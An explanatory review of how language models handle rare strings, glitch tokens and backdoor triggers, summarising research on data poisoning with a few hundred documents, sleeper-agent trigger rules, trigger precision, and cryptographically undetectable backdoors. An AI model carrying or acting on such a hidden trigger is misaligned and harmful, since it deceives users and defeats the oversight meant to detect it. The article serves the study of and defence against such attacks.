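# How language models respond to rare or unseen trigger strings, including backdoored inputs

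## What rare strings, triggers and backdoors are

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on very large collections of documents, mostly from the public web, by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts those documents well. Most of what people later type into it resembles something in the collection, but the model also returns probabilities for text that does not, such as a mistyped product code, a username that turned up on one forum, or a run of symbols that nobody has written before.

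Someone who gets documents into a language model's training data can tie a string to a behaviour of their choosing. The model may then behave normally until that string appears in the input. Researchers call the string a trigger and the learned rule a backdoor.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single bytes. The model then looks up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes step by step. The algorithm starts from a body of text split into bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats. To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into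 bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. This encodes frequent words as single tokens and nonsense words as several short ones.

*ByT5* (2021) describes a standard earlier approach in which a system keeps a fixed list of words and replaces every other word with one shared "unknown" token, so the model cannot tell one unfamiliar word from another. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, applied byte-pair encoding (BPE) to bytes. Any computer text is a sequence of bytes, and a byte has only 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that contains all 256 can spell out any string. GPT-2's vocabulary had 50,257 entries. *Bit-level BPE* (Moon, 2025) credits byte-level encoding with largely eliminating out-of-vocabulary text in large models.

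The model treats the probability of a whole text as a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · … · p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To predict the next token, a language model's last layer computes a score zᵢ for every entry i in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Exponentials are positive, and dividing by their total makes the results sum to one, so any set of scores yields a valid distribution. There is no built-in output for "input not recognised". A model can generate the words "I don't know that term" only by putting high probability on those tokens, as it does with any other text.

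The guarantee applies only to text that fits into the model's context window, and it doesn't cover every token sequence, because some can't be produced from text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found "unreachable" vocabulary entries that no text produces, often because of configuration errors. They also found special control tokens, which some systems filter out of user input.

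### Three ways for a string to be rare

A string may be a single token that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Developers often build the tokeniser from a different and smaller dataset than the model's, so a string can be common enough in the tokeniser's data to become a token but almost absent from the model's. BPE also creates tokens for fragments of longer words. One Qwen vocabulary includes "rastructure" because it is a step in building "Infrastructure", though the fragment seldom appears alone. Land and Bartolo explain that in models with separate input and output tables, a training step that does not include a token leaves its input embedding unchanged, apart from any general shrinking of the weights. A token that never occurs therefore keeps an embedding near its starting value or near zero. The layers above receive a vector unlike those they normally process, and such tokens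 are called glitch tokens because of the erratic results.

Other strings are new sequences of familiar tokens, as nearly every long prompt is. In an extreme case, even ordinary text can be encoded as an unfamiliar sequence. The string " cat" is normally one token, but the vocabulary also allows it to be encoded letter by letter. The tokeniser always picks the same "canonical" encoding, so the alternatives never occur in training. Zheng and colleagues randomly re-encoded the questions of 20 benchmarks in this way. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. Models that had only been pretrained did badly, answering letter-by-letter prompts with misspelt, repetitive near-nonsense. Most of the robustness appeared with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on example instructions and responses.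 So familiar tokens do not guarantee a sensible reply, and how a model responds to strange input depends heavily on its post-training. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports large differences between languages, models and tasks, so the English results do not carry over everywhere.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of rarity experimentally. They blocked the last merge for the glitch tokens of two models, so that the same text reached the model as smaller pieces. This alone repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B. For many strings, the problem therefore seems to lie in the token rather than the text, but I think it would be premature to attribute all of it to poor training.

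In two of the three tests, the model has to spell the token or count its characters, and both tasks are probably easier when the token reaches the model in pieces.

Other strings do occur in training, but only in poisoned documents, which somebody wrote or altered to tie the string to a behaviour. Every token in such a string may be familiar, but unlike a new sequence, the string has appeared in training, followed each time by the same kind of continuation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters with only 250 poisoned documents.

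### What "undefined" can mean

A model with fixed weights gives a definite output distribution for any fixed input, including a string it never saw in training. People sometimes call its behaviour on such a string undefined, which is true only in the sense that the data the model is supposed to match has no example of what follows the string.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Position* that the training distribution doesn't define a correct continuation for a prompt that has probability zero under it. The probability of a continuation given a prompt is p(prompt and continuation) / p(prompt), which is 0/0 for such a prompt. The model still has a distribution over continuations there, but that distribution doesn't affect the training loss or the test loss, because such prompts never appear in the data.

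One demonstration uses a toy language whose only sentences are some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No grammatical sentence begins with abaa, since an a may never follow a b. A transformer trained on this language still balanced the a's and b's when completing such prompts in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. The researchers then trained two more models, adding a loss term that encouraged balanced completions in one and discouraged them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their rates of balanced completion differed widely.

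The 43.7% came from something other than the fit to the data. Researchers call such influences inductive biases, meaning tendencies of the architecture and training procedure to favour one function among the many that fit equally well. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) proposes that the relative simplicity of the competing rules should determine which one a model carries over to such prompts.

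Unlike the toy language, web text has few prompts to which one could confidently assign a probability of exactly zero. The argument weakens only a little for very rare prompts, because a prompt counts in the average loss in proportion to its probability. If a prompt makes up one billionth of the data and the model's error adds 10 units to its loss on that prompt, the average rises by one hundred-millionth of a unit. A few hundred poisoned documents also have a negligible effect on the average loss, but they still move the weights, because training proceeds in steps on small batches, and a batch that contains a poisoned document pushes the model towards the planted association. The training data therefore supply a continuation for the trigger itself, but they may supply none for a string that differs from it by one token. How far the planted behaviour spreads to such strings depends on the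 inductive biases.

### Backdoors and their scores

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model, which they call a sleeper agent, as one that follows a conditional policy. With x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = pᵗ(y | x) if T is in x, and pᵇ(y | x) otherwise

Here pᵇ is the baseline behaviour and pᵗ the target behaviour. The target can be one fixed sentence or a whole range of outputs, such as insecure code. The definition doesn't require malice, and Bullwinkel and colleagues allow for a user who includes poisoned data by accident. Nor does it require data poisoning. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 200 experiments, includes attacks that alter a model's weights or hidden states directly. Usage varies slightly. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the 250-document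 experiment uses "backdoor" for the trigger phrase, whereas the formula describes the whole rule.

In the condition "T is in x", T need not be rare, or even a single string. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare a rare-string trigger, which hardly occurs in normal text, with an ordinary-string trigger, which arises naturally in use. Their ordinary-string trigger is a family of file paths that contain a company's name, and they test it on paths that no poisoned document contained. Even when T is one fixed string, the formula describes the rule an attacker wants the model to learn. The trained network may have learned a condition that matches that rule on the training documents but differs from it on other inputs.

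Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German when they see a trigger, and used three measures to check how closely the learned rule matches the intended one. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the target behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs with a similar but different string on which the model behaves normally. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, lists only ASR and accuracy on clean samples as the usual measures. A model can score well on both even if many strings similar to the trigger also set off the target behaviour.

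An ASR also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. Hu and colleagues report Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 samples shows the target behaviour. Their largest model reached 92.7% with the ordinary-string trigger. Pass@32 makes sense for a deployed system that receives the trigger many times, but it is far higher than the single-sample rate. A prompt that produces the behaviour in 7% of single samples has about a 90% chance of counting as a success, since 1 − 0.93³² ≈ 0.90. For a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues instead measure the rise in perplexity (how improbable the generated tokens are) when the trigger is present.

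These scores alone are not enough to establish that the poison caused the behaviour, so Hu and colleagues also gave the triggered prompts to models trained without poison. Those models never produced the target command.

An example with invented counts shows how the scores can differ. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of three made-up words, and a tester runs 1,000 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Target behaviour | Normal behaviour | Score |
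|---|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 990 | 10 | ASR 99.0% |
| With no trigger | 2 | 998 | Clean accuracy 99.8% |
| With a near-trigger | 650 | 350 | Near-trigger accuracy 35.0% |

The third row shows that the model has learned a condition met by many strings besides the trigger, so the backdoor is less precise than the first two rows suggest. Clean accuracy did not reveal this because ordinary prompts do not contain made-up words. To identify the condition, the tester has to divide the near-triggers into groups. If 480 of the 500 that keep the first word of the phrase set off the target behaviour, but only 170 of the 500 that replace it do, then the first word accounts for much of the effect. The 170 need another explanation. Perhaps any odd phrase in that position sometimes sets off the behaviour, which the tester could check with a further 1,000 prompts containing unrelated made-up words.

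Souly and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern. When they trained checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on a few batches of entirely poisoned text, clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat. Near-trigger accuracy recovered to nearly 100% with further training on clean text.

### Three predictions

If a model has learned to match a trigger exactly, it shows the target behaviour only when that trigger is present. Attack success rate (ASR) and near-trigger accuracy are both high, and changing a single token of the trigger stops the behaviour.

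If a backdoored model has learned a feature broader than the exact trigger, other strings with that feature also set off the behaviour, even if no training document contained them. The feature could be one word of the trigger, its meaning, its format or its strangeness. Near-trigger accuracy is then low for variants that keep the feature and high for variants that lack it.

Fallback is the prediction that a model, clean or poisoned, will respond to a string nobody planted roughly as if the string were absent, or treat it as a typo or an unfamiliar name. This is compatible with exact matching, since a poisoned model can activate its backdoor only on the exact trigger and show fallback behavior for other strings. Erratic output like that caused by glitch tokens is evidence against fallback.

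Some kinds of evidence test these predictions better than others. Proofs and toy languages can show which behaviors the training objective leaves undetermined, but not what a large model does in those cases. Rare tokens in unpoisoned models test fallback without an attacker. Altered versions of a planted trigger give the most direct test of whether a model matches the exact string or responds to a broader feature, because the experimenter knows which strings were absent from the training data. Triggers that consist of a category or a rule show that a model can learn a broad condition when its training examples require one, but not that it would form one from a single fixed string. Experiments that vary the mix of poisoned and clean documents measure how much exposure the association needs and whether clean examples make the trigger condition more precise. Later clean training shows whether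 the response outlasts the poison, although a fall in ASR cannot distinguish an erased rule from a suppressed one. Measurements inside a model can find a signal that accompanies the trigger, but researchers must intervene on that signal to show that it drives the output. A search for unknown triggers can prove that a backdoor exists by finding a string that works, but finding nothing proves much less because nobody can try every string.

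## What theory says about inputs absent from the training data

One explanation for why so few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor is that training on clean documents doesn't reverse their effect on certain weights. Gradient descent adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss on the current batch. If a weight has no influence on the output for a document, its gradient for that document is zero, so training on the document doesn't change it. So if some weights affect the output only when the trigger is present, clean documents cannot undo the changes that poisoned documents made to them.

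### A small model of the gradient argument

What follows is a simplified model with invented numbers, not a proof about transformers. Let p be the probability of the target behaviour and z its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose that

z = b + w·t

where t is 1 if the trigger is in the input and 0 otherwise. The number b sets the log-odds for ordinary text, and w is the extra push from the trigger. After each document, gradient descent on the usual log loss makes the change

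w ← w + η(y − p)t

where y is 1 if the document shows the target behaviour and 0 if it does not, and η is the step size, here 0.5. Clean training has already brought b to −6, so the target behaviour has a probability of about 0.25%, and w starts at zero.

In a clean document t is 0, so w doesn't change. A poisoned document raises w by 0.5(1 − p), which is almost 0.5 at first because p starts near 0.

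| Poisoned updates (k) | Log-odds with the trigger | Probability of the target behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | 0.25% |
| 10 | −1.23 | 22.6% |
| 20 | 1.16 | 76.2% |
| 40 | 2.50 | 92.4% |

The table is the same whether the model also trains on a thousand clean documents or a million. Poisoned documents also push b up, but the example leaves this out because b affects every clean document, so clean training soon pushes it back down. The updates shrink as the model learns. The first ten add 4.77 to the log-odds, and the last twenty add only 1.34.

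If the trigger is instead a common word that also appears in 1% of a million clean documents, then t is 1 and y is 0 in those 10,000 documents, and each one lowers w by 0.5p. Each decrease is tiny while p is small, but there are 250 such documents for every poisoned one. The weight settles where the upward and downward updates balance, at 40(1 − p) = 10,000p, which gives a probability of about 0.4% and log-odds of −5.5. The 40 poisoned documents therefore have little effect, and an attacker facing twice as much clean text would need twice as many to reach the same probability. With the rare trigger, only the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered, which is also the pattern in measured poison counts.

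The same model has something to say about precision. Take a trigger of three made-up words, each with its own weight:

z = b + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + w₃t₃

Every poisoned document contains all three words, so the three weights receive identical updates. If they share the total rise of 8.50 from the table, each ends at 2.83. An input with only two of the words then has log-odds of −0.33, and the target behaviour appears 42% of the time. With one word, it appears 4% of the time. No training document has two of the words without the third, so training neither weakens the association nor limits it to inputs with all three words.

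A trigger made of three common words in an unusual combination behaves differently. Clean documents contain each word separately and push the three weights back towards zero, so a model that only adds up the words' weights cannot learn the trigger. It needs another feature that is active only when the words occur together. Clean documents lack that combination, so the feature's weight can grow as in the table, and the resulting trigger is precise. Triggers made from rare combinations of common words should therefore be more precise than triggers made from rare words, which experiments with altered triggers can test.

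In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) apply the gradient argument to a backdoor built by hand, in which a separate part of the network checks for the trigger. That part computes a negative value on any input without the trigger. If it ends in a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for every negative value, the gradients for the weights behind it are zero, so further training on clean data does not change them.

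Few weights in a transformer are used only when the trigger appears. The input embedding of a token that occurs only in the trigger comes close, at least in models with separate input and output embedding tables. But the attention and feed-forward layers that carry the signal from the trigger to the output also process every clean document, so clean training can disturb them. Weight decay, which many training procedures use to shrink weights, also erodes an association that no document renews. The argument explains why clean data might oppose a rare trigger only weakly, but training on that data can still change the model's response to the trigger.

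### A theory with an adjustable trigger

The logistic model treats a trigger as simply present or absent. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses triggers whose strength can vary, as the brightness of a sticker in a photograph can. The data form two classes, labelled +1 and −1, each a Gaussian cloud of points in many dimensions. The clouds have the same shape, given by a covariance matrix, and are centred at μ and −μ. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set from the negative class, adds α·v to each example and relabels it as positive, where v is a fixed direction of length one and α is the strength of the training trigger. The test-time trigger has the same direction but its own fixed strength.

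The linear classifier multiplies each input by a learned list of weights θ and takes the sign of the sum. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ on large weights. Most of the theory covers the case where the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, because textbook results for unlimited data miss some of the effects.

The ASR depends mainly on the component of θ along v, which Flynn and colleagues call the trigger alignment. For the squared loss, and for a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, it has approximately the form

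h(α) = c₁α / (c₂ + c₃α²)

with positive constants that do not depend on α. This rises from zero, peaks at α = √(c₂/c₃), and then falls. A weak training trigger leaves little imprint. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight along v is enough, and the penalty keeps it small.

To illustrate with invented numbers, if fitting a poisoned example takes a push of 4, a trigger of strength 2 needs a weight of 2, while a trigger of strength 20 needs a weight of 0.2. A test trigger of strength 0.5 then contributes 1.0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. With the logistic loss, this decline happens for the same reason that the updates in the table above shrink. The gradient fades once the model fits the poisoned examples well.

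The theory also predicts that a trigger of a given strength does the most damage when it lies along the direction in which the clean data vary least. The variance of the clean data along the trigger, s², enters the equations in the sum λ + τs², where τ is a positive constant that depends on the loss and the data. Variation in the clean data therefore acts like an extra weight penalty in that direction. If the clean data do not vary in that direction, only λ limits the weight. This case is the continuous counterpart of a rare word that appears in no clean document.

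Flynn and colleagues tested the predictions on two classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Logistic regression followed the theory closely. ResNet-18, a standard image network outside the theory's assumptions, matched the general shape of the predictions, with its ASR peaking at an intermediate training strength when the trigger was two by two pixels. Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger.

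Much of this does not apply to language models. Words in a prompt have no equivalent of brightness, and it is unclear whether repeating or lengthening a trigger would have the same effect as making it brighter. The peak also depends on the trigger having different strengths in training and at test time. Someone who poisons text would normally use the same string at both stages, and if the two strengths are equal, the trigger's effect is α·h(α) = c₁α² / (c₂ + c₃α²), which rises and levels off without a peak. A transformer also learns its own features, whereas the linear classifier is given them. Finally, the theory treats the poisoned share φ as fixed, while the language-model results concern the absolute number of poisoned examples.

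For the question of exact triggers, the most important fact is that the classifier is linear. Adding half of v shifts its score by half as much, so a linear classifier cannot learn to respond to a trigger without also responding partly to similar inputs, whatever its training data. Only the low-variance result applies to text, and only as an analogy.

### Reversion to a default output

Neither model covers a string that shares nothing with the trigger. For such inputs the fallback prediction has some theory behind it, most of it from image classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that networks drift towards one particular output as their inputs become less like the training data. They call it the optimal constant solution, meaning the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore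 its input:

f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

For an ordinary classifier, f* is the frequency of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training pictures show cats, the network's prediction should move towards "70% cat" as the pictures it is given become less like the training pictures.

The experiments used seven image datasets and one dataset of Amazon reviews, with convolutional networks for the images and DistilBERT, a small transformer from 2019, for the text. The researchers measured how unusual each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data, then measured the distance between the network's predictions and f*. Across the datasets and three loss functions, the predictions moved closer to f* as the test sets became more unusual.

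The evidence is weakest for text. The unusual reviews came from different users, and the researchers kept only those that the model had misclassified, to widen the gap. A model's predictions are probably less confident on inputs it misclassifies, so this selection alone may have moved the predictions towards f*.

Under the proposed mechanism, training leaves each layer sensitive to a fairly small set of directions, and the internal signals of familiar inputs lie mostly along them. The signals of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the network's constant terms (its biases). Kang and colleagues observed this shrinkage in networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, and found that the contribution of the constant terms was close to f*. They also proved a version of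 the result for simplified ReLU networks.

An older theoretical result seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that wide ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach linear functions along any straight line out from the origin, so their outputs can keep growing. But the proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues used rotated, blurred or redrawn pictures of ordinary size. Prompts are closer to those pictures, because every token's embedding comes from a fixed table and no choice of string can make one arbitrarily large.

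The exceptions that Kang and colleagues found are directly relevant to triggers. When they altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from f*. Speckled noise had a similar effect on a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. A very unusual input can therefore still excite a feature that the network uses. A trigger in a backdoored model is designed to do this, and a near-trigger may do it to a lesser degree, so this mechanism should produce fallback only for strings that fail to excite the features the trigger uses.

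Taken literally, the hypothesis also fits language models badly. The optimal constant prediction for the next token is the overall frequency of each token, so a model that reverted to it would produce a jumble of commas and common words instead of the ordinary reply that "fallback" is supposed to mean.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models answer unfamiliar questions with an intelligent "blind guess" learned during fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning examples require facts that the pretrained model does not know. The model cannot easily learn the right answer to each, but it can lower its loss by learning which kinds of answer go with such examples in general. It then falls back on this guess when it later meets unfamiliar questions.

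The experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D, and TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. In one version of the MMLU training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

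The TriviaQA experiment distinguishes a model's default guess on unfamiliar questions from a general habit of giving the same answer. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. Another was trained on the same proportion of "I don't know" answers, but these were not linked to unfamiliar questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity.

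Reinforcement learning gave matching results. Correct answers earned 2 points and wrong ones lost 3. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, guessing at random among four letters scored better, averaging −1.75, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. It declined to answer them when declining carried no penalty.

So a small part of the fine-tuning data can set the default response, and a developer can choose what that response is. But these questions resembled the fine-tuning data in form and were unfamiliar only in content. Kang and colleagues distinguish them from prompts that look unlike anything in fine-tuning, and say models tend to answer such prompts with nonsense. A rare string in an otherwise normal question falls somewhere between these two cases.

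None of the experiments above used a backdoored model, so applying their results to near-triggers is an extrapolation. If the fine-tuning data contain many odd strings followed by ordinary replies, the best blind guess for a new odd string is an ordinary reply, and near-trigger accuracy should be high. If odd strings appear only in the poisoned examples, the best blind guess is the target behaviour, and the same tendency that produces fallback in a clean model would produce fuzzy triggers in a poisoned one. To test this, one could add clean examples with unrelated odd strings to the poisoned data and measure near-trigger accuracy again.

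### Triggers that are exact by construction

Unlike a linear classifier, a neural network does not have to respond to weakened versions of its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this by constructing networks whose backdoors depend on cryptographic checks. They consider a company that trains a classifier for a client and keeps a secret way to change its decisions.

The simpler construction uses a checksum. The designer divides an input's numbers into n groups and draws a secret bit for each group, which sets whether the count of non-negative numbers in that group must be odd or even. An input passes only if every group meets its condition. When it passes, one chosen number in the input determines the output. Otherwise the network behaves like the original. A given input passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ over the choice of secret bits, which is about one in a trillion for n = 40, and Goldwasser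 and colleagues have values of n such as 2,048 in mind. Anyone who knows the secret bits can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group.

Flipping one sign in an input that activates the backdoor changes one count from odd to even or from even to odd, which turns the backdoor off. Flipping a second sign in the same group turns it back on. The triggering inputs are therefore scattered, with no two differing by only one sign but some differing by two.

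The second construction replaces the checksum with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but anyone with the public key can verify. The network treats one part of its input as a message and another as the signature. If the signature is valid, the message determines the output. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.

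Under that assumption, nobody without the secret key can efficiently find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original, although someone who reads its weights may notice the signature-checking machinery. Having working triggers does not help, because altering one produces an invalid signature, except with negligible probability, and the network then behaves normally. Measured near-trigger accuracy would therefore be essentially 100%. Many other valid inputs exist, so a trigger seems isolated only because no feasible search without the key can find them.

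The designer here can choose whether the trigger must match exactly. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message from a damaged copy, can make the trigger work despite small changes.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to text. Its backdoored language model contains an honest model, a malicious model, and a check that decides which one responds. The check extracts a hidden binary message from the prompt and feeds it to a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from true randomness. If the output equals a stored number, the malicious model responds. An obfuscator scrambles the whole program.

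The backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights. The first step of the argument replaces the stored number, which the generator produced from a secret seed, with a truly random one. No efficient test can detect the replacement. The generator turns m-bit seeds into 2m-bit outputs, so it can produce at most one in 2ᵐ of the possible numbers, and almost certainly no message now passes the check. The altered program therefore behaves exactly like the honest model on every prompt. The second step uses the defining property of the obfuscator, which is that no efficient test can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with identical behaviour and equal size.

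This proof needs stronger assumptions than the signature construction. It assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, for which cryptographers have candidate constructions, and a method of hiding messages in prompts, which Kalavasis and colleagues take as given. It also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models, so the comparison is between two obfuscated networks. The researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical. To activate the backdoor, the hidden message must match exactly, but the prompt's wording need not. Many differently worded prompts could carry the same message, so a tester who changed the wording might or might not destroy it.

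In a construction closer to ordinary training, Goldwasser and colleagues also show that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers a standard algorithm starts from. The trainer otherwise runs the algorithm faithfully on the client's own data. The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. The researchers leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if training also adjusted those weights, as it does in a language model.

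In all these cases, somebody designs the check or the random weights that serve as one. An attacker who poisons training data has much less control, because the poisoned documents show only which inputs should produce the target behaviour. A cryptographic check and a crude detector for one odd word may fit those documents equally well, but there is reason to expect gradient descent to find the crude detector first. In the example with three made-up words, each word's weight reduced the loss on its own, so each grew from the first update. With a checksum, an input that satisfies 39 of 40 conditions gets the same output as one that satisfies none, so gradient descent can't learn the check step by step.

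## Rare tokens and unintelligible strings in models that nobody poisoned

Researchers can test the fallback prediction on glitch tokens, which occur in ordinary vocabularies. Models sometimes respond as if the token were not there, but they have also answered with unrelated words, endless repetition or insults.

### How glitch tokens came to light

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens by accident and described them in February 2023, in a post named after the best-known one, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the space is part of the token). They were working on a method for generating prompts, in which an algorithm adjusts the input embeddings to maximise the probability a model gives to a chosen word. To see which tokens lie close together, they clustered the token embeddings of GPT models and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same few tokens kept appearing, whatever the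 cluster was about. These tokens looked like leftover text from web pages, such as usernames, pieces of shop software and labels from computer games.

ChatGPT answered "distribute" when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. They set the temperature to 0, at which a model should always choose its most probable token. This ruled out all but a few thousand tokens, and a second round with ChatGPT left 374. They judged 241 of these "merely confused". Many were fragments like "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 were "truly weird". The GPT-3 model's replies to these included claims that it had not heard the question, different words, spelled-out nonsense and insults. Some replies changed from run to run even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several continuations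 had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

*solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* partly attributes these tokens to a mismatch between the tokeniser's training data and the model's. Readers commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post traced several of the tokens to usernames from a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment. Some of these members had posted tens of thousands of times. The readers suggested that the tokeniser's data included these comments, which made the usernames frequent enough to become tokens, and that OpenAI then filtered the comments out of the model's training data.

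An untouched token gives the model an unfamiliar vector at the input, and it can also cause trouble at the output. Each training step lowers the score of every token except the correct next one, so a token that is never correct has its score lowered at every step. Land and Bartolo explain that the output embeddings of such tokens drift in a common direction, which lets the model give them all very low scores. A model may therefore fail to repeat a token because the input vector carries no information or because it has learned never to produce that token, and the repetition test cannot distinguish these causes. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embedding table for input and output, so training that lowers a token's output score also changes its input vector.

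At least one of the odd replies looks like fallback. A LessWrong reader asked ChatGPT about a glitch token made of three Chinese characters, and ChatGPT replied that the question lacked information. When asked to repeat the question, it wrote only "What is?", as if the token had been missing from the prompt. This anecdote covers only one token, but it shows that a token can fail the repetition test without producing a bizarre reply.

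### Detection from weights and from behaviour

No single position in the embedding table marks glitch tokens in every model. Rumbelow and Watkins found many of them close to the average embedding in GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's tokeniser, but among the farthest from it in GPT-2 XL. Land and Bartolo therefore use different indicators for different designs. Where the input and output tables are separate, they look for input embeddings of unusually small length. Where one table does both jobs, they average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused and measure how far each token's embedding e points away from that average u:

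C = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

The result is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. The researchers then prompt the model to repeat each of the 2% most suspicious tokens and confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

Land and Bartolo checked the indicators for OLMo v1.7 against training token counts supplied by its developers. The indicators tracked each token's count across ten orders of magnitude. Testing the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, while testing only the shortlist of 993 confirmed 175, so the shortlist misses few. Across the models they tested, confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

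Researchers could not inspect the weights of closed models, so they tested candidate glitch tokens from open models with the same tokeniser. All of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o failed on many of these tokens. Some hallucinated a different string and then could not tell it from the original, and others repeated themselves. GPT-4o came with a new tokeniser and new glitch tokens, several apparently from Chinese advertisements.

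Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search by behaviour instead. They ask the model to repeat a token t and calculate the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σᵥ P(v | t) log P(v | t)

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Running the model on every token would be slow, so the algorithm measures the entropy at one token and uses the gradient to estimate it for the 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts. On ten models, an average of 612 of the algorithm's first 1,000 proposed tokens were glitch tokens, 10.5% more than with the best earlier method. Searching by entropy probably finds some kinds of glitch more readily than others,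 because a token that a model confidently repeats as the same wrong word, such as ChatGPT's "distribute", would have low entropy.

### What counts as a glitch

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed catalogue of symptoms. The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 entries across three tokenisers.

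They sorted the tokens by form into five groups: joined words such as "ByPrimaryKey", meaningless runs of letters, punctuation, mixtures of letters and punctuation, and strings with characters outside basic English text. They also sorted the replies into five groups: misspellings, refusals or statements of inability, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. When GPT-4 failed to repeat a token, it produced random characters in 72% of cases and repeated or queried the question in 24%. Llama 2 7B's failures were more evenly spread, with 30% random characters, 27% repeated questions, 27% misspellings and 16% unrelated answers. Part of this difference comes from the vocabularies, because models produce random characters mainly in response to punctuation tokens, which made up 48% of GPT-4's glitch tokens and only 5% of Llama 2 7B's.

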